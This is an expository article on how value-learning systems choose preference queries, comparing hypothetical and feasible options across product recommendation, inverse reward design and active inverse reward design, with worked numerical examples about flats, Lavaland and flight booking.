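# Choosing queries for preference elicitation in value learning: idealised versus feasible options

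## What a value learner asks, and what makes an option idealised or feasible

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that infer what people want from evidence, so that programmers don't have to specify it all correctly in advance. Much of the evidence comes from questions. For example, a shopping site has customers pick which of two cameras looks better, a robotics lab has people compare two clips of an arm reaching for a plate, and a company that trains language models pays people to mark the better of two replies. A value learner is any system that infers what people want from such answers, or from other feedback, and acts on what it infers.

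People get tired of answering questions, so a value learner can ask only a limited number. Market researchers have run surveys that ask people to compare options since the 1970s, and a typical one stops at about ten comparisons (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*). The choice of options in each question therefore matters. A designer can use only options that the person could really have, or can invent options to suit the question.

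Some vocabulary is needed before the choice can be stated exactly. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, start from a household robot that picks plates off a kitchen table. Some owners want it to move fast, others want it to stay well clear of obstacles. One whole movement, written as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. A feature is some measurable aspect of it, such as speed or distance to the nearest obstacle. A reward function gives every trajectory a number, higher for what the owner wants more, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features:

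R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Learning the reward function then means learning the weights. A query is a question to a person, usually about which of two options they prefer.

The choice set consists of all the options from which the person was choosing. When someone compares two clips on a screen, the set is clearly those two clips. But someone who teaches a robot by guiding its arm chooses from all the movements they could have made, without being shown a list. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that a learner can get such an unseen set wrong and so draw worse conclusions. The feasible set, by contrast, consists of the options that could really be had or carried out where the learner will act.

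### From an answer to a belief

People make mistakes, so an answer is evidence and not proof. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann choice model. If a person with reward function r chooses from a set C, then

P(choose x) = exp(β × r(x)) / (sum of exp(β × r(y)) over every option y in C)

or, more briefly, P(choose x) is proportional to exp(β × r(x)). People usually pick the better option and err more often when the options are close. For two options only the gap in reward matters. With β equal to 1, a gap of 1 sends 73% of answers to the better option and a gap of 3 sends 95%. The number β measures reliability. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity it becomes perfect, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains.

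Psychologists and economists know the formula as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, after work from the late 1950s. Its two-option form, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is standard in language-model training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons there can reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten to the reward of every reply would not change any answers. Jeon and colleagues also offer a justification for the formula, which is that it follows from assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, and assuming as little as possible beyond that.

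The formula is still a crude model of a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of their own aims, and that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. Most methods also use a single fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that answers likely to be biased count for less. Nothing in the formula depends on whether x exists, so a learner that uses it with one β trusts an answer about an imaginary flat as much as an answer about a real one with the same gap in reward.

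Given a choice model, Bayes' rule turns an answer into a revised belief:

P(r after the answer) ∝ P(the answer, if r is true) × P(r before the answer)

The more likely a candidate reward function made the person's answer, compared with its rivals, the more probability it gains. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. If the person never errs, the update simply rules out every reward function that scores another option in the choice set above the chosen one.

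### What a question is worth

There are two common ways to score a question before asking it, and they can disagree badly.

Information gain is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Write H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then

information gain = H(r) − expected H(r after the answer)

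Bıyık and colleagues rearrange this into a form that is easier to read:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer, if r were known)

The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure how to answer even with settled preferences, and it counts against the question. Stanford's course slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the aim as "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer." Suppose the plate-clearing robot has no idea which speed between 0 and 10 metres per second its owner likes. Asking about 4.9 against 5.1 splits the range in half, but the owner can't tell the two apart, so the answer is close to noise. Wider contrasts work better, which already favours artificial options somewhat, since real alternatives may not differ enough.

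Value of information is the expected improvement in the decision that the learner will make. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for a software assistant told to "book a flight to London" by someone who has said nothing about budget or layovers. Let V(belief) be the expected value of the best action available under a given belief. Then

value of information = expected V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now)

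To compute a question's value, the assistant lists the possible answers, works out what it would book after each, averages the values of those bookings weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of booking straight away. It then subtracts a penalty for bothering the user and asks only if the result is positive. Before that penalty, the value can easily be zero, but it can't be negative if the assistant reads the answers correctly, because the same bookings remain available and it can ignore an unhelpful answer.

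One of Dong and colleagues' tests shows how much the two measures can differ. In a version of Twenty Questions, the assistant had to name one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a payoff of 10. If every candidate is equally likely, the animal is more uncertain, at 6.6 bits against 3.9 for the disease. A learner trying to gain the most information would therefore focus on the animal, while one trying to gain the most value would mostly ask about the disease.

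Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the measures directly on ambiguous requests for facts. They built one assistant that asked a question whenever the value of information justified it, a nearly identical one that used information gain instead, and a third that kept asking until its uncertainty had fallen far enough. When the assistants ran on GPT-5.4-mini and had to commit to a final answer, the two that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the value-based one but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models played the users, so the difference may not be the same with real people. The reason for it is general, though. Often only a little of what an assistant could learn about a person affects the decision at hand, as Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) had already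 pointed out for recommender systems in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*.

Value of information is defined relative to a decision. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) observes that some interviews are conducted without a particular decision in mind. A learner that will serve someone for years is in much the same position, since nobody can yet list the options it will face. Information gain can still be computed in these cases, and it does not depend on whether the options are feasible.

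### Three ways to idealise an option, and one way to idealise a person

An option is idealised if its description ignores some real limit. These limits can be quite different in kind, and arguments about "hypothetical" questions often fail to distinguish them.

In the plainest sense, an option is idealised if it doesn't exist or nobody could carry it out. Vendrov and colleagues let a computer vary the attributes of products freely while it searches for a good question, whether or not any product on sale matches, and they call the results hypothetical items. A robot movement that the motors could not produce is also idealised in this sense. Such options are useful because a catalogue may contain no pair of products that isolates the trade-off in question. However, the learner may end up with a precise account of something irrelevant. *GUIDE* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier system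 in which a language model invented the features for people to weigh. Weights on invented features may not predict real decisions, so *GUIDE* takes its features from data on real alternatives.

An option that exists can still be idealised if the question leaves out its drawbacks. For example, a question about a flat on the market might omit the rent, or an assistant might ask whether you would like a report done thoroughly without mentioning that it would then not be ready until Thursday. People answer sincerely, but the learner will later have to act where those drawbacks apply. Leaving out details can still be reasonable. Vendrov and colleagues show people only a few attributes at a time because comparing complete products is tiring. This is harmless as long as people treat everything unmentioned as equal. If they assume that the nicer product has a higher price, their answers also reflect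 their views on price.

In the remaining case both options can be perfectly real, and the idealisation lies in the standard of comparison. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Counting only the reward collected during the clip, the first car does better, since it has not hit anything yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues capture that preference by scoring behaviour on its regret, its shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

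regret = V\*(start) − (reward collected + V\*(end))

where V\*(start) and V\*(end) are the most reward that perfect behaviour could still collect from the first and last moments of the clip. Perfect driving has zero regret. The doomed car has a great deal, because its V\*(end) is terrible. Judging clips this way requires people to recognise perfect behaviour when they see it, which, as the same researchers admit, is less likely where the judge has little expertise.

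Idealising an option is different from idealising the chooser. Many philosophers of welfare idealise the chooser when they hold that what is good for you depends on what you would want if you were better informed or thought more clearly. Roberto Fumagalli defends one such view in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Asking a tired and ill-informed tenant about a palace that doesn't exist idealises only the option. If we instead speculate about what a perfectly informed tenant would choose from this week's listings, the chooser is idealised and the options are real.

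### A tenant and seven flats

A small example shows how an imaginary option can help a learner. A tenant values a flat at s − k × c, where s is its size in tens of square metres and c is the commute in tens of minutes. The learner knows this formula but not the value of k, which is equally likely to be 1 (the tenant hardly minds commuting) or 3 (the tenant hates it). For now, the tenant answers without error.

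| Flat (s, c) | Available | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | today | 7 | 5 |
| (6, 2) | today | 4 | 0 |
| (5, 1) | today | 4 | 2 |
| (12, 4) | never | 8 | 0 |
| (6, 1) | never | 5 | 3 |
| (10, 3) | next month | 7 | 1 |
| (7, 1) | next month | 6 | 4 |

Today the flat at (8, 1) is best either way. Asking which of the three the tenant wants therefore teaches nothing, since both kinds of tenant give the same answer. (A question about the two losing flats would leak a little. A tenant with k = 1 is indifferent between them, and if indifferent tenants toss a coin the question yields about 0.3 bits. It still wouldn't change which flat to rent.)

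The learner could also ask about two flats that do not exist, (12, 4) and (6, 1). A tenant with k = 1 would choose the bigger flat and a tenant with k = 3 the nearer one, so the answer reveals k completely, giving one full bit of information. That information has no value for today's decision, because the learner recommends (8, 1) both before and after the question, at an expected value of 6.

Next month only (10, 3) and (7, 1) are on offer. Without knowing k, the learner expects 4 from the first and 5 from the second, so it recommends the second. If it knows k, it can recommend the better flat for each tenant, worth 7 or 4, for an average of 5.5, so the imaginary question now has a value of 0.5. If the tenant errs as the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts, the answer carries about 0.72 bits and its value drops to about 0.4.

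This result depends on two assumptions. First, the learner must ask its question before the real options are known. If it could wait until next month, it could ask about the two real flats, which separate the tenants just as well, and the imaginary pair would lose its half-point advantage. Second, tenants must apply the same k to imaginary flats as to real ones. Suppose a tenant who hates commuting picks the 120 square metres anyway, because there is no lease to sign and no train to catch. The learner then concludes that k is 1 for every tenant and recommends (10, 3) to everyone, for an average value of 4, which is less than it would get by asking nothing.

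Distortion can also run the other way. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to ask why individual wants should guide social choice if people adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. The fox may tell you his taste when you ask about grapes within reach, but his answer about the high ones may show only that he has given up on them. Yet if he has already trimmed his wants to fit what he can get, questions limited to what he can get will never uncover the rest. The problem is to work out when asking about options outside the feasible set helps and when it spoils the answer.

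## Recommending products: items that exist and items that do not

In product recommendation the feasible set is the catalogue, so one can calculate what a system gains by asking about products outside it. Researchers in this area mostly assume that people have fixed tastes and apply them in the same way to real and imaginary products. That assumption rules out cases like the tenant who forgets about commuting when the flat is imaginary. It leaves the simpler question of whether asking about imaginary products would help even if everyone answered sincerely and consistently.

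### What a system may ask about and what it may recommend

Vayanos and colleagues distinguish between the query set, which contains the items a system may use in its questions, and the recommendation set, which contains the items it may finally recommend. The two sets can differ, since a firm might ask about a product that it could design but does not yet sell, or about one that is out of stock. Somebody could produce every item in either set, so the items in these questions are only mildly idealised.

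Vayanos and colleagues' motivating case is housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. Officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but find it very hard to spell out all their priorities. Because the stakes are so high, Vayanos and colleagues avoid relying on a probability distribution over what officials want. Their method keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far, and each new answer rules some out. A person may favour the slightly worse of two items, so the method allows for some inconsistency across the answers, up to a fixed total.

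The method then chooses questions by solving

max over questions, min over answers, max over recommendations, min over remaining weights, of the person's utility

It chooses the questions that guarantee the best recommendation even if the answers are as unhelpful, and the true weights as unfavourable, as possible. A variant minimises worst-case regret instead.

These two criteria can differ on whether a question is worth asking. In the earlier example, next month's flats are (10, 3), worth 7 or 1 depending on the tenant, and (7, 1), worth 6 or 4. Without asking, the system can guarantee a value of 4 by recommending (7, 1). Learning k does not raise that guarantee, because the tenant may turn out to hate commuting, and the best flat for that tenant is worth 4. However, it reduces the worst-case regret from 1 to 0. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if the recommendation set is convex, meaning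 that any blend of two permitted items is also permitted, no question can raise the guaranteed utility.

They tested the method on randomly generated items and simulated people, scoring guaranteed utility on a scale where 0 is the level guaranteed without questions and 1 the level guaranteed with full knowledge. When the system had to fix all its questions in advance, five well-chosen questions reached 0.72 and ten reached 0.78, against 0.44 and 0.56 for random ones. When it could adapt each question to earlier answers, it guaranteed at least 0.91 after ten questions, while none of the five alternatives exceeded 0.54. The method was built to maximise guaranteed utility, so some of its lead is unsurprising. After ten questions, the item it recommended had an average true rank of 4.3, slightly worse than a Bayesian competitor's 4.0.

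### Why real items are enough for a last question

This leaves open whether a query set should extend beyond the recommendation set, but a theorem from a decade earlier settles the question under fairly strict conditions. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed that the most valuable question of a given size is also the best shortlist to recommend. The relevant part of their argument assumes that the person never errs, that the system has one question left before it must recommend something, and that it knows which items it will be able to recommend.

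The system can ask a user to choose between any two items, x and y, either of which may be imaginary. It can work out beforehand that it would recommend x′ if the user chose x, and y′ if the user chose y. Both x′ and y′ are real, because the system recommends only real items. Asking the user to choose between x′ and y′ is at least as good as asking about x and y.

1. Under the original question, the person ends up with x′ or y′, depending on the answer.
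2. Suppose the system shows the person x′ and y′ instead and hands over whichever they pick. A person who never errs picks the better one, and so does at least as well as before, whatever their tastes are.
3. The system doesn't have to hand over the item picked. It can treat the pick as an answer, revise its beliefs and recommend something better if there is anything better. On average this can only help.

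Putting the steps together,

value of asking about x′ and y′ ≥ value of letting the person take x′ or y′ ≥ value of asking about x and y

The same argument applies to questions with more than two options. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, conclude that including an infeasible option is "pointless". They see this as a practical advantage, because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

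The flats illustrate the proof. After the imaginary question, (12, 4) or (6, 1), the system would recommend (10, 3) next month to a tenant who picked the first and (7, 1) to one who picked the second. The replacement question is therefore (10, 3) or (7, 1), which separates the two kinds of tenant just as well. With today's flats, the system would recommend (8, 1) after either answer, so the replacement "question" contains only that flat. It is still as useful as the imaginary question, which had no value for today's decision.

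If customers answer without error, the theorem also means that a shop doesn't have to choose between showing them things they will like and showing them things that reveal their tastes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) point this out in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, and note that it holds for worst-case regret as well as for expected value. The replacement step also gives a fast search method, which starts with some question and replaces its items repeatedly until they stop changing. On a set of 187 items this took 0.15 seconds, compared with about half an hour for an exact search for the most valuable question. With 506 items it took 0.05 seconds, compared with two weeks. The fast method can settle on a question that isn't the best one.

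The 187 items were real student rentals. In later tests, simulated tenants compared two of them at a time without error, and the better search methods found the ideal flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions. Because the search takes many questions rather than one, and real tenants make mistakes, it matters how much of the theorem still holds when its conditions fail.

### Errors, further questions and unknown catalogues

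Step 2 of the proof needs a person who reliably picks the better item. Under the Boltzmann model that depends on the gap between the options, and real items may well be closer in value than invented ones. Here is what the two questions are worth for next month's decision under three assumptions about errors:

| How the tenant answers | Imaginary pair, (12, 4) or (6, 1) | Real pair, (10, 3) or (7, 1) |
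|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Errs 10% of the time, however large the gap | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Boltzmann model with β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The imaginary pair does better than the real pair only in the last row. Each kind of tenant sees a gap of 3 between the imaginary flats, but a tenant with k = 1 sees a gap of only 1 between the real ones and so errs far more often when choosing between them. In the middle row, the error rate doesn't depend on the gap, so the imaginary pair has no advantage. Viappiani and Boutilier prove in general that the equivalence between the best shortlist and the best question still holds when the error rate is constant.

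For Boltzmann errors they prove a limit on the damage. If two options differ in value by z, the expected loss from picking the wrong one is

z ÷ (1 + exp(β × z))

People rarely make mistakes when the gap is large, and a mistake loses little when the gap is small, so the expected loss peaks in between. The peak is about 0.28 ÷ β, when the gap is about 1.28 ÷ β and people err 22% of the time. Replacing a question about two imaginary items with its real counterpart therefore never loses more than 0.28 ÷ β. In the flat example, the loss is 0.12.

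The limit of 0.28 is less reassuring when even the best question is worth little. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with five items and very noisy answers, the best question was worth 0.020, and the pair that made the best shortlist was worth only 0.005 as a question. The difference of 0.015 is far below the limit, even though it is three quarters of the best question's value.

Further questions cause a different problem, even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose four flats are on offer and each has one attraction: a garden, a balcony, a garage or a study. There are four equally likely kinds of tenant. Each kind most wants a different one of these and ranks the rest in the order listed. A question about any two real flats can single out only one kind of tenant. For example, if the choice is between the garden and the study, everyone except the study-lover takes the garden. After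 two such questions, the system can give three of the four kinds their favourite.

If the system begins with an imaginary choice between a flat with a garden and a balcony and a flat with a garage and a study, the tenants split two and two. A second question, about two real flats, then identifies each tenant, so all four get their favourite. With only one question, the system could satisfy at most two kinds of tenant, whether the flats were real or imaginary, as the theorem implies. An imaginary item can thus be a good opening question because it sorts people into groups that later questions can divide. In a ten-question survey, this could matter for the first nine questions.

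The theorem also fails if the system doesn't know its future catalogue, because to replace an answer with a real item, it has to know what it would recommend after that answer. The item must be available when the system acts, but not necessarily when it asks. For example, a letting agent who already has next month's list can ask about those flats today, even though nobody can rent them yet. Without the list, the agent can say only that a tenant with k = 1 will get whichever new flat suits such a tenant, which doesn't identify a flat to show anyone.

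### Searching among hypothetical items

Asking about items outside the catalogue can also reduce computation. A shop with a million products has about 500 billion possible pairs to ask about. Even the replacement method has to search the whole catalogue repeatedly for the best recommendation after each answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoided most of this work by letting the items in a question vary continuously.

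Each item is represented as a list of numbers, which may be visible attributes or coordinates that a program has learned from people's ratings. The value of a question is then a smooth function of those numbers. A computer can start with two arbitrary points as the items to compare, calculate which small changes would make the question more valuable, make them, and repeat. Software for training neural networks does this procedure, called gradient ascent, very quickly. It doesn't work directly on a catalogue because the catalogue has no items between one camera and the next, so the computer can't make small changes.

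The search usually ends at points where no product exists, and if the coordinates came from ratings, there may be no way to describe such a point to a customer. Vendrov and colleagues warn that replacing each point with the nearest real product can ruin a good question, since the two products might differ only in some respect that reveals nothing useful. They instead use Viappiani and Boutilier's replacement step and ask about the products they would recommend after each possible answer. In this version of the method, customers see only real products, and the hypothetical ones are used only in the search.

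One variant also discourages the search from straying too far. It subtracts a penalty, called a regulariser, from the value of the question:

penalty = λ × (sum, over the items in the question, of the squared distance to the nearest real item)

A larger λ pulls the hypothetical items harder towards the catalogue. But the search can get stuck near a mediocre real item, and finding the nearest real item means looking through the catalogue again. Another variant leaves the hypothetical items unconstrained and alternates between improving the question and looking up the real recommendations that would follow from it.

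Vendrov and colleagues compared these variants with older methods on simulated users who made Boltzmann errors. On 5,000 artificial items, the alternating variant needed five questions to cut regret from 10.45 to 1.0, and the older methods needed seven. On 1,682 films from the MovieLens ratings data, the alternating variant and the replacement method each needed six questions to cut regret by about 90%. A simple heuristic, which picks two sampled users at random and asks about their favourite films, needed five. The penalty brought no advantage over alternating on the opening question about these films, where the variant with the penalty scored 0.080 in value of information and the alternating variant scored 0.083.

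The results were weaker on a sample of 200,000 books from Goodreads, where the continuous methods found opening questions worth about 0.076, against 0.089 for the others. They became competitive over a whole series of questions when the search started from sampled users' favourite books, which are real items, instead of from points chosen to divide the users evenly. Vendrov and colleagues suspect that the books have a structure that the even division misses. Information about real items therefore seems to help even methods that temporarily ignore them.

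The continuous methods are clearly faster on large catalogues. With a million books and 500 sampled users, the fastest variant chose a pair in 0.94 seconds and the alternating one in 2.96, while a greedy search that adds one item at a time took 4.26. For questions with five books, the times were 1.00, 3.14 and 17.62 seconds. On the small film catalogue, the greedy search was far faster than either. The film experiments also illustrate a problem with planning only one question ahead. An exhaustive search for the most valuable next question reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but then lost its lead.

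### Asking about parts of items

Customers do see something idealised in the same researchers' partial comparisons, which name only a few attributes, such as comedy or drama. These questions are less tiring, and someone who has seen neither of two films can still answer them. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem does not account for these advantages, because it covers the value of an answer but not the difficulty of the question.

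Formally, the condition that people treat everything unmentioned as equal means that a person's answer must not depend on how the missing attributes are filled in, provided they are filled in the same way for both options. This holds if value is a weighted sum of attributes, since whatever the options share cancels out. Vendrov and colleagues require that some real film match each description, but not that there be two real films identical except for the attributes mentioned. A catalogue will often contain no such pair.

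The method was tested on 10,307 films described by 100 tags. When there were few options and each named a single tag, it found questions close to the best possible. A greedy search did better when there were more options and each named several tags. The tag "predictable" made for an informative question, but people who enjoy predictable films would probably not describe their taste that way. This weakness would have been hard to spot from the scores because the simulation did not include that reluctance.

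By 2026, assistants built on language models were using the value-of-information calculation and asking their questions in ordinary words. "Do you mind a layover?" is in effect a partial comparison, and it makes it easy to forget that the direct flight may cost more. Dong and colleagues' flight-booking assistant already works out what it would book after each possible answer, so it could show the user those flights, with prices, and let them choose. If the user chooses without error and this is the last question, Viappiani and Boutilier's proof guarantees that the resulting booking will be at least as good on average as the one that would have followed the original question.

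## Inverse reward design: asking a designer to compare reward functions

A flight-booking assistant can show the user the flights it could book, but a robot's designer often doesn't know where the robot will work. Designers therefore write a reward function, watch what it makes the robot do in a few test environments, and edit it until the behaviour looks right. This shows only that the function works in those environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the finished function as evidence of what its designer wants, much like an answer to a question, rather than take it literally. The function the designer writes is called the proxy reward, and the one that captures what they want is the true reward.

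### What a written reward function is evidence for

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to drive to a pot of gold. She wants it to get there quickly and avoid grass where possible. Her test maps contain only grass and dirt, so she chooses sensible values for those. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight into it.

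The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the one they had in mind while writing:

P(proxy, if r is the true reward) ∝ exp(β × r(behaviour that the proxy produces in training))

If the behaviour is partly random, r is an average over what might happen. This is the Boltzmann choice model again, with reward functions as the options. Alice chooses from all the functions she could have written, and the value of each one to her is the value of the behaviour it leads to on her test maps. Bayes' rule then gives

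P(r, given the proxy) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × r(training behaviour)) ÷ Z(r)

where Z(r) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. Without Z(r), a candidate that gives high marks to all behaviour would look probable whatever she wrote.

Two candidates for the true reward might differ only in the value they give lava, with one giving it 0 and the other −10. The training map has no lava, so both give every possible route there the same reward, and both make Alice's proxy equally likely. Her proxy therefore doesn't change their relative probability. This holds even if she explicitly wrote a zero next to lava, because any other number would have produced the same routes.

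To calculate Z(r) exactly, the robot would have to plan a route for every function Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's function and then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, so the numbers she wrote matter only through the route they produce.

### Lavaland

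Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava.

A posterior doesn't keep a robot out of lava by itself. A robot that maximises its average reward over the posterior behaves as if the average reward function were certainly true, which throws the uncertainty away. The Lavaland robot instead draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them:

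chosen path = the path with the highest sum, over its steps, of the lowest reward that any sampled function gives that step

Some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. The robot could instead judge each path by the single function that gives the whole path the lowest reward, but that worked less well in the tests. A single sampled function would then have to penalise every harmful type of terrain at once.

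Identifying which reward function gives the lowest reward also requires a common zero point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which path ranks highest under it, but it can change which function gives the lowest reward. The best results came from setting the zero at the average features of the training behaviour, which makes that behaviour the standard of comparison.

One test concerned the forgotten lava. Another gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, although Alice's function might rely on only one of them. In the test map, some cells were lava but registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for these cells, while the cautious robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed. In these simple maps, inverse reward design reliably avoided both problems.

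A harder version had no separate feature for lava. The robot received 50 noisy readings from each cell, and the proxy came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The results were nearly as good as before, but every method did worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it then had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

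The main drawback is that the robot is also cautious about good surprises. If nobody mentioned gold during training, it will avoid a pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would remedy this. They did not test the method on human designers.

### What the best flight hides

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes a form for those questions. The designer chooses from a small set of reward functions, judging each by the behaviour it produces in the training environment. The method then updates the posterior as inverse reward design does, picks another set, and repeats.

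They explain the benefit with a flight-shopping agent. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Here is a version of the example with all the numbers filled in:

| Flight | Layover | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | no | yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | yes | no | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice's first reward function just subtracts the price, so the agent picks the $6 flight. She sees that the $7 nonstop flight is better and adds a penalty of 5 for a layover. The flights now score −11, −7 and −13, so the agent picks the $7 one, and Alice thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten about overnight flights. The $6 and $7 flights are both overnight, so comparing them drew her attention only to the layover. If the agent later has to choose between a $7 overnight flight and a $9 daytime flight,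 both nonstop, it will buy the overnight one, although Alice would gladly have paid the extra $2.

Plain inverse reward design doesn't solve this. Let L be what Alice would pay to avoid a layover and N what she would pay to avoid a night flight. Her finished function shows only that the $7 flight is the best of the three. It beats the $6 flight if L is more than 1, and the $8 flight if N is less than L + 1. If L is 5, N could equally be 3 or 0.

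The active method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers:

- Function A subtracts the price. It picks the $6 flight.
- Function B subtracts the price and a further 3 for an overnight flight. The flights score −9, −10 and −8, so it picks the $8 one.

Both flights have a layover, so they differ only by $2 and a night's sleep. Alice chooses B, the $8 flight, because its total cost to her is 13, compared with 14 for the $6 flight. The agent can now infer that N is more than 2, which is enough for it to buy the $9 daytime flight later.

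Alice would never want to use either of these reward functions, since both ignore something she cares about, but she could book either of the flights. The question is artificial because it excludes the $7 flight. If that flight were available, she would take it, and her choice wouldn't show which of the other two she prefers. Similarly, comparing the two losing flats revealed a little about how the tenant valued commuting, while picking the best flat revealed nothing about it.

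The question is valuable only for later bookings, since the agent buys the $7 flight today whatever Alice answers. Nobody can list the flights for those later bookings yet, so Viappiani and Boutilier's argument for asking only about items one would recommend doesn't apply, because it requires a known catalogue.

A learner could find out a lot this way. Suppose ten reward functions lead to ten different behaviours and the designer never errs. Asking the designer to pick the best function has ten possible answers, while comparing the functions two at a time can reveal their full ranking, which is one of up to 3,628,800 possibilities. With a short list, the learner also doesn't have to guess which functions the designer considered.

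### Short lists and sliders

Mindermann and colleagues call a question like the one above a discrete query. It presents a short list of complete reward functions, and the designer chooses the one whose behaviour they like best.

To build a list, the learner starts with a function drawn at random and then repeatedly adds whichever function most increases the expected information gain. This greedy procedure takes much less computation than comparing whole lists, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five functions from a pool of 100, while the greedy search needs at most about 500 evaluations. Limiting the pool to 100 functions loses few behaviours, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The learner also works out in advance what each function in the pool would make the agent do, so the designer doesn't have to wait for planning.

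In a feature query, the designer sets the weights on a few features while the others stay fixed. Alice might get a slider for the overnight penalty, with the price weight fixed at −1 and the layover weight at 0. The agent picks the $6 flight when the penalty is below 2 and the $8 flight when it is above 2, so she can answer by moving the slider and watching the flight change. She doesn't need to know the exact penalty, because settings of 3 and 9 lead to the same flight and count as the same answer.

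The learner chooses greedily which weights to free. It also adjusts the fixed weights to make the question as informative as possible, which took only a few seconds per question even in the most computationally demanding settings. The fixed weights matter because they determine what Alice sees. If the layover weight were fixed at −5, the agent would stay with the $7 flight until the overnight penalty passed 6, and the learner would get much less information from the slider about the values in between.

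### Tests with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent chose from 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly generated features. In the other, it moved around a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, where it should approach "hot" objects and avoid "cold" ones. A simulated designer answered 20 questions about one training environment. After each answer, the agent planned with its average reward function in 100 new environments, and the researchers measured its regret there.

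One experiment tested whether questions with short lists of reward functions help, by comparing randomly chosen lists of different lengths. The longest list contained all 10,000 candidate reward functions, which is the same as full inverse reward design. Long lists did better on the first question, because choosing from everything quickly identifies the best behaviour. Asking for the best again adds little, and short lists led to less regret in new environments after as few as five questions.

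Choosing lists by information gain helped further. Its advantage over random lists grew with more questions, presumably because a random list rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy lists did as well as the best of 10,000 random ones. Feature queries worked well even with a single slider.

In another test, the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, but the designer still saw only simple weighted sums. The learner could still infer the complicated function because it learns from the behaviour and not from the formula that produced it. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, its uncertainty fell sharply but it performed badly in new environments, so a fall in uncertainty does not reliably show that the questions are working.

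These tests all used simulated designers rather than people. The designers followed the Boltzmann model, and the learner was told exactly how reliable they were. The simulated designers also knew the true reward of every behaviour, whereas people can find it hard to compare two bad behaviours. If one reward function makes a robot knock over a vase and another makes it stand still all day, a real designer may have no clear idea which is worse. Mindermann and colleagues offer feature queries partly as a way around this problem, since the effects of one or two weights are easier to follow. But the method gets its advantage from questions about suboptimal behaviour, which people may answer least reliably. Longer lists also looked better in the simulations than they might with people, because a longer list didn't make choosing any harder for the simulated designers.

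Mindermann and colleagues give three reasons for showing the designer reward functions, even though the designer judges them by behaviour. There are far fewer reward weights than possible movements, so good questions are easier to find. Every behaviour shown is the best one according to some reward function, which makes it easier to understand than a random movement. A slider can also cover hundreds of functions at once.

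### Choosing the environment

If the training map has no lava, no list of reward functions will reveal what Alice thinks of lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the environment as well as the question. Some of the theory for choosing environments already existed.

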